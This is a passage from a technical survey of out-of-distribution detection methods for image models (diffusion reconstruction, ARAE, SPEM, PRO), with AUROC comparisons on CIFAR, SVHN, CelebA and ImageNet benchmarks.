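| SVHN | 50.2% | 49.9% | 58.2% |

Unlike the other two, the diffusion model had clearly learned how faces and clothes are arranged. The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-10, whose objects appear in more varied positions.

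The method is now mainly of historical interest. It needs 5,050 passes through the diffusion network per image, even with a fast sampler that cuts the number tenfold. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a score that takes much less computation. It adds noise to the image several times, removes it in a single step each time and averages the errors. The paper uses low noise levels because its ID and OOD images are all satellite pictures, which differ more in detail than in overall structure. Yang and colleagues instead moved the reconstruction from pixels to pretrained features.

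For natural photographs, simple scores on frozen encoders now work better than diffusion reconstruction of pixels. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Graham and colleagues reached 68.5% with diffusion reconstruction, while Barkley and colleagues reached 100% with Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 features. The Mahalanobis score requires one pass through the encoder.

### Resistance to deliberate changes

Small deliberate changes to an image can fool a reconstruction detector, and learning to undo such changes is a natural defence. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, first look for the change δ, with no pixel altered by more than ε, that moves an ID image's code the furthest. The autoencoder then learns to restore the original image and keep the code in place:

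L = ‖x − Dec(Enc(x + δ))‖² + γ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x)‖²

The weight γ is 0.1. To test the defence, Salehi and colleagues trained detectors on the digit 8 and altered the ID test images to raise their reconstruction error. On unaltered images, ARAE's AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 95.3% for LSA, a competing autoencoder. Pixel changes of up to 0.05 lowered ARAE's AUROC to 86% and LSA's to 56%, and changes of up to 0.1 lowered them to 76% and 17%. The defence therefore reduced the loss in AUROC but did not eliminate it.

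This attack makes familiar images look unfamiliar. Salehi and colleagues did not test the reverse, which an attacker would use to get an unfamiliar image past the detector. Their results on natural images are also weaker than they appear. The mean AUROC of 71.7% they report on CIFAR-10, with one class at a time as ID, leaves out five classes that scored below 60%, so the mean over all ten classes must be below 66%.

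PrincipaLS, a defence that Lo, Oza and Patel proposed in 2021, instead projects the code onto principal components learned from the ID class, so that less of the attack's perturbation reaches the decoder.

### Adding noise according to similarity

Two recent methods leave training alone and perturb the image only at test time. The first, SPEM, aims to repair the likelihood of a pixel flow. Kim starts from the observation that a flow gives noisy images low likelihood. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to the SVHN images was enough to bring the AUROC close to 100%. A detector can't add noise only to the OOD images, since it doesn't know which they are, so SPEM uses a pretrained encoder to decide how much noise each image gets:

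x′ = x + α(1 − s)n

Here n is standard Gaussian noise, α is 0.4, and s is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any ID training image. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6. The score is the flow's log-likelihood of x′. The encoder is a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and SPEM caps unusually large feature values before comparing them.

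The table gives AUROCs on ten pairs with a flow called ResFlow. "Noise only" means the flow receives α(1 − s)n without the image, with α = 0.1. "Similarity alone" uses s as the score, without any flow.

| ID set | OOD set | Flow likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.56% | 99.15% | 99.42% | 99.54% | 97.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 2.77% | 93.59% | 94.60% | 95.30% | 86.68% |
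| CelebA | SVHN | 1.63% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.46% | 98.30% | 98.76% | 98.94% | 99.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 87.97% | 92.06% | 94.40% | 94.45% | 94.50% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.67% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.50% | 99.93% | 99.89% | 99.90% | 99.89% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.19% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
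| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.86% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |

On these pairs, essentially all of SPEM's improvement over the flow comes from the encoder. Similarity alone equals or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and trails by 0.03 points on the other. Kim does not claim that SPEM outperforms similarity alone, and presents SPEM mainly as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends more on an image's randomness than on its content.

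The noise-only result makes sense because a noise image contains 3,072 independent values, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%. The flow's likelihood falls as the noise gets stronger, so the flow just converts the similarity score into a likelihood, with a small error added. Including the image can even make detection worse. With Glow in place of ResFlow, removing the image raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 86.6% to 93.4%, though the noise setting also differed.

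SPEM clearly beats nearest neighbours on two pairs, probably because it caps the features. Without the cap, SPEM's AUROC fell to 95.4% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and to 84.7% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, both below the nearest-neighbour scores.

Kim also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a weaker signal. This experiment used SVHN as ID and replaced the real similarities with random numbers that gave an AUROC of 76% on their own. SPEM then reached 78% to 82%, so the flow did contribute. But the same flow scored above 99% on these pairs without added noise, so in this test SPEM's noise hid most of what the flow could detect.

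None of the ten pairs tests near-OOD detection on natural images. On one such pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the flow adds little, so SPEM would presumably do about as well as the encoder's similarity score.

### Lowering the classifier's confidence

PRO, which Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs a trained classifier but no density model or decoder. It relies on the observation that small changes to an image lower the classifier's confidence more for OOD images than for ID images. If g(x) is a confidence score, such as the highest class probability, PRO uses the lowest value it can find nearby:

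g*(x) = min g(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

To find it, PRO takes up to seven small steps and keeps the lowest score it reaches. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers g. Suppose an ID photograph starts with a confidence of 0.95 and an OOD photograph with 0.97. If the search lowers the first to 0.92 and the second to 0.60, the detector then ranks them correctly.

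An earlier method, ODIN, changes the image in the opposite direction to raise confidence, which tends to make near-OOD images look more familiar. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC was 82.2%, below the 87.2% from the unaltered highest class probability.

The table gives AUROCs for two confidence scores with and without PRO. Generalised entropy accounts for how the probability is spread over the classes. The robust classifier was trained to withstand image corruptions.

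| ID set and classifier | OOD images | Highest class probability | With PRO | Generalised entropy | With PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 88.2% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | Near-OOD average | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, standard | Near-OOD average | 76.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% |
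| ImageNet-1K, standard | Far-OOD average | 85.2% | 85.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

PRO helps most on CIFAR-10. With the standard classifier and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it cut the FPR95 of the highest class probability from 53% to 38%, a larger improvement than the change in AUROC suggests. The robust classifier gave the best results, which fits the explanation, since its training stabilises confidence around ID images but not around OOD images. On the same pair of datasets, nearest neighbours on the standard classifier's features did slightly better than PRO, with an AUROC of 89.7%, and Mahalanobis distance on the largest DINOv3 encoder reached 97.0%.

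On ImageNet-1K, the training improves detection by less than 1 point when the score is the highest class probability, and makes it slightly worse when the score is generalised entropy. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifts the scores of ID images more as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, many ID photographs probably also resemble a second class closely, so a tiny change can lower the model's confidence in them almost as easily as in an unfamiliar image.
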